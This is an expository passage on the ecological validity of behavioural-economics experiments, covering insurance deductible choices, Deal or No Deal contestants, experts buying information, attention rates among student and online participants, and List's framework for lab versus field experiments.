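The average pattern may carry over even when individuals are hard to predict. Home insurance offers a test, because customers choose their deductible, the part of any claim they pay themselves. In 2010 the economist Justin Sydnor reported that, among about 50,000 customers of an American insurer, those with a $500 deductible typically paid about $100 a year more in premiums than they would have with a $1,000 deductible. Fewer than 5% of customers made a claim in a year, so the extra $500 of cover was worth less than $25 a year on average.

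Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain how much these customers paid. Somebody with only $10,000 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would pay about $25.60 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $500. The 1992 prospect-theory formulas give about $41, which is still less than half of what customers paid. In 2013 Levon Barseghyan and colleagues estimated from other insurance data that households treat small chances of a claim as much larger than they are, which fits the laboratory pattern for unlikely losses. But insurance records do not show what customers believed or why they chose a deductible, so they may instead have overestimated the chance of a claim or accepted whatever deductible the agent suggested.

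In 2011 Barseghyan and two colleagues compared the deductibles that the same households chose for home and car insurance. Many households were more cautious about their homes, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis that one stable attitude to risk explained both choices. The disagreement between laboratory tasks therefore does not arise only because the tasks are artificial.

Television game shows offer large prizes with stated odds. In *Deal or No Deal* a contestant owns a sealed case containing one of a known list of prizes. As the contestant opens other cases, the list shrinks, and a "banker" repeatedly offers a sure sum for the sealed case. Each offer is like one row of a price list, except that the top prize in the Dutch version was €5 million. In 2008 Thierry Post and colleagues analysed the choices of 151 contestants in three countries. They found that people took more risk after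 opening cases had left them with prospects either worse or better than they had expected. One Dutch contestant, with only €10 and €10,000 left, refused a sure €6,000 for an even chance with an expected value of €5,005, and won €10.

Post and colleagues also had students play the game for prizes 1,000 or 10,000 times smaller, and their choices were similar at both scales. This seems to conflict with Holt and Laury's finding that participants became more cautious when the prizes grew. People may judge an offer against what they had hoped to win in that game, so that €6,000 looks small after a chance of millions. These results support the laboratory finding that reference points matter, and show that large stakes do not make people maximise expected value. But producers choose contestants partly for their personalities, and contestants play in front of a cheering studio audience, so their choices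 may differ from those people make elsewhere.

### Experts who buy information

Practitioners might avoid the mistakes that students make. The economist John List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, uses a classification of experiments that helps to show what each comparison can establish:

| Kind of experiment | Participants | Setting | Do participants know about the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
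| Laboratory | Usually students | Built by the experimenter | Yes |
| Artefactual field | People from the market in question | Built by the experimenter | Yes |
| Framed field | People from the market in question | Natural tasks, goods and stakes | Yes |
| Natural field | People from the market in question | Their everyday activities | No |

The closest comparison for the information tasks is *How Is Information Valued?* (Hoffman, 2016), a framed field experiment in which people who run internet businesses guessed the price and quality of actual websites and were paid for correct answers. They could buy an imperfect signal about the answer. Their demand rose much too slowly with the value of the information, so they paid too little for signals that were worth a lot and too much for signals that were worth little.

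Experts doing a task from their own trade showed the same pattern as students did with urns. *How is Information (Under-) Valued?* (Hoffman, 2011), an earlier version of the study, reports that over 80% of the experts systematically underpaid for highly accurate signals. Many were also overconfident, which makes information seem less valuable. Suppose an expert is right 60% of the time but expects to be right 80% of the time, and can buy an independent signal that is right 75% of the time. Following the signal would raise the expert's accuracy by 15 percentage points, but the expert would trust their own guess even when the signal contradicted it, and so would see no reason to buy. Experts still underpaid for valuable signals after Hoffman adjusted for overconfidence, so it was not the whole explanation.

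This is stronger evidence for ecological validity than the analyst story, because the participants did not have to imagine the job. The study still differed from their ordinary work, since the experts knew about it and a wrong guess lost them a payment rather than a customer.

Other practitioners have shown some of the patterns seen in laboratory subjects, including the money managers who violated the independence axiom in 1992. In 2005 Michael Haigh and List gave an investment game to students and to professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. Both groups bet less when they saw the results more often, as loss-averse people would, and the effect was larger among the traders. Experience sometimes helps, though. List reported in 2003 that experienced sports-card dealers were much less prone than novices to overvalue an object because they owned it.

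Evidence is mixed on whether people who are behind take more risk when pay depends on rank. Brookins and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which fund managers who were behind the average halfway through the year made their portfolios riskier, and a study of chicken farmers in which weaker producers adopted riskier methods. The forecasting game gave some signs of similar behaviour. But another study they cite found that leading fund managers took more risk and those behind took less.

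### Students and online workers

Most experiments recruit students or online workers, and the choice affects the data. In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) spent about $1,650 on each of three groups: 74 students in a laboratory, 385 people on the recruitment platform Prolific and 548 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. All had passed a comprehension quiz.

Participants played four games in pairs, and in two of the games one option was clearly better. In one of these, if the partner chose A, a player earned $17 by choosing A and $16 by choosing B. If the partner chose B, the player earned $12 by choosing A and $10 by choosing B. Choosing A also raised the pair's total earnings, so neither a selfish nor a generous player had reason to choose B. From these choices, and from whether people favoured the option listed first, Gupta and colleagues estimated that 14% of the students,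 19% of the Prolific participants and 60% of the Mechanical Turk participants ignored the incentives.

Inattentive participants shrink the differences an experiment measures. If a change in the game raises the share of attentive people choosing an option by 20 percentage points, the measured difference will be about 17 points in the laboratory, 16 on Prolific and 8 on Mechanical Turk. An experimenter can make up for this by recruiting more people, at about $3 each on Mechanical Turk against $22 for a student. Recruiting more people does not correct an average that careless answers pull towards the middle of a price list, so inattention is a bigger problem for studies that measure how far people are from expected value than for those that compare versions of a game.

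The 60% rate of random choice does not apply to every online experiment. If it had applied to Freeman and colleagues' online workers, at least 30% of them would have taken the gamble when they faced a single choice, but only 23% did. Gupta and colleagues also mention growing concern about a recent decline in the quality of Mechanical Turk data.

Students differed from the online groups in more than attention. In the other two games, cooperating raised the pair's earnings but cost the player money, and students responded more than either online group when Gupta and colleagues changed how tempting it was to be selfish. This may be particular to games about cooperation. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv, who compared a whole cohort of undergraduates, the students who volunteer for laboratory experiments and an online sample. The levels of some behaviours differed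 between these groups, but for many behaviours the groups responded to changes in similar ways. So a student sample is more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size.

### The case for and against the laboratory

In 2007 List and Steven Levitt made an influential case for scepticism, arguing that laboratory behaviour depends on being watched, the moral meaning of the choice, the context, who volunteers and the size of the stakes, all of which differ outside the laboratory. Their main examples came from experiments on generosity, in which typically 60 to 80% of people give some of their money to a stranger. Few people do that on the street. Choosing between two gambles in private has less moral meaning, so this objection is weaker for the experiments on risk. Being watched may matter more in experiments on gathering evidence, because a student who feels watched may turn extra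 cards to look careful.

List's 2026 paper puts most of these differences into a formula for the gap between the effect an experimenter measures in the laboratory and the effect in the market itself:

gap = effect of different people + effect of an artificial setting + effect of being watched + effect of volunteering

A framed field experiment such as Hoffman's removes the first two terms, and a natural field experiment removes all four. But even a perfect natural experiment on a shop's customers in Atlanta in 2026 does not show how customers in Phoenix will behave in 2030. List also argued for more natural field experiments in a *Nature* article that June, which the blog Conversable Economist (2026) discusses as an answer to the problem of generalising from small studies. List sees no contradiction, because the two kinds of experiment answer different questions.

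The laboratory's main advantage is that experimenters can create the conditions a theory assumes. Sydnor could not tell whether insurance customers disliked risk or misjudged their chance of a claim. An experimenter who states the odds, or shows them on a moving bar, can separate these explanations. Researchers also need to know the exact value of a signal to establish that people oversample, and they seldom know it outside the laboratory. But List concedes that experimenters cannot guarantee that participants understand the task as intended, a weakness that the dispute over mirrors exposed.

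List also cites evidence that a study's design affects its results more than who takes part does. One study randomly assigned thousands of people to different designs for testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. A review of 86 studies found that results varied more with design and analysis than with the population studied. Replacing students with other volunteers is therefore not enough to show that a result generalises, and testing it with several different tasks may do more.

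This evidence weakens one of List's own arguments, that economists should measure quantities such as a person's risk aversion in the laboratory and then use them in models of markets. This works only if a person's risk aversion is the same in the laboratory and the market, but Pedroni and colleagues found that it differed even between two laboratory tasks.

### Good tests and poor predictors

A task can test a theory well and still predict individual behaviour poorly. Experimenters test theories by comparing averages, in which individual errors largely cancel, but a task can predict individuals only if it detects lasting differences between them.

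Suppose that a higher price makes people buy two fewer balls on average. The true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 balls, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 1.5 balls to each person's result. With 54 people, the standard error of the average is about 0.2, so the average fall is clear. But the reliability of an individual result is 0.5² / (0.5² + 1.5²) = 0.10. If the same people repeated the task, their two results would have a correlation of only about 0.10, and neither could have a correlation of more than about 0.32 with anything they did outside the laboratory.

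Experimenters want tasks that make nearly everyone react the same way. Such tasks are good tests, but they can be worse measures of how people differ because they leave few differences to detect. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that tightly structured tasks may overpower people's usual tendencies in this way.

The usual remedy for low reliability is to give each person more tasks. If every task measured the same trait with a reliability of 0.25, averaging seven of them would raise the reliability to 0.70. But Frey and colleagues found that a score combining several tasks with gambles was little more stable over time than scores from single tasks, as would happen if people's approach to gambles changed from month to month.

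The forecasting game can show how pay and feedback change the average amount of evidence a group gathers, and an employer might reasonably try similar changes with real staff. But the number of cards a person turned would be a poor basis for hiring them as an analyst, because it was almost unrelated to their measured caution even in the same session.
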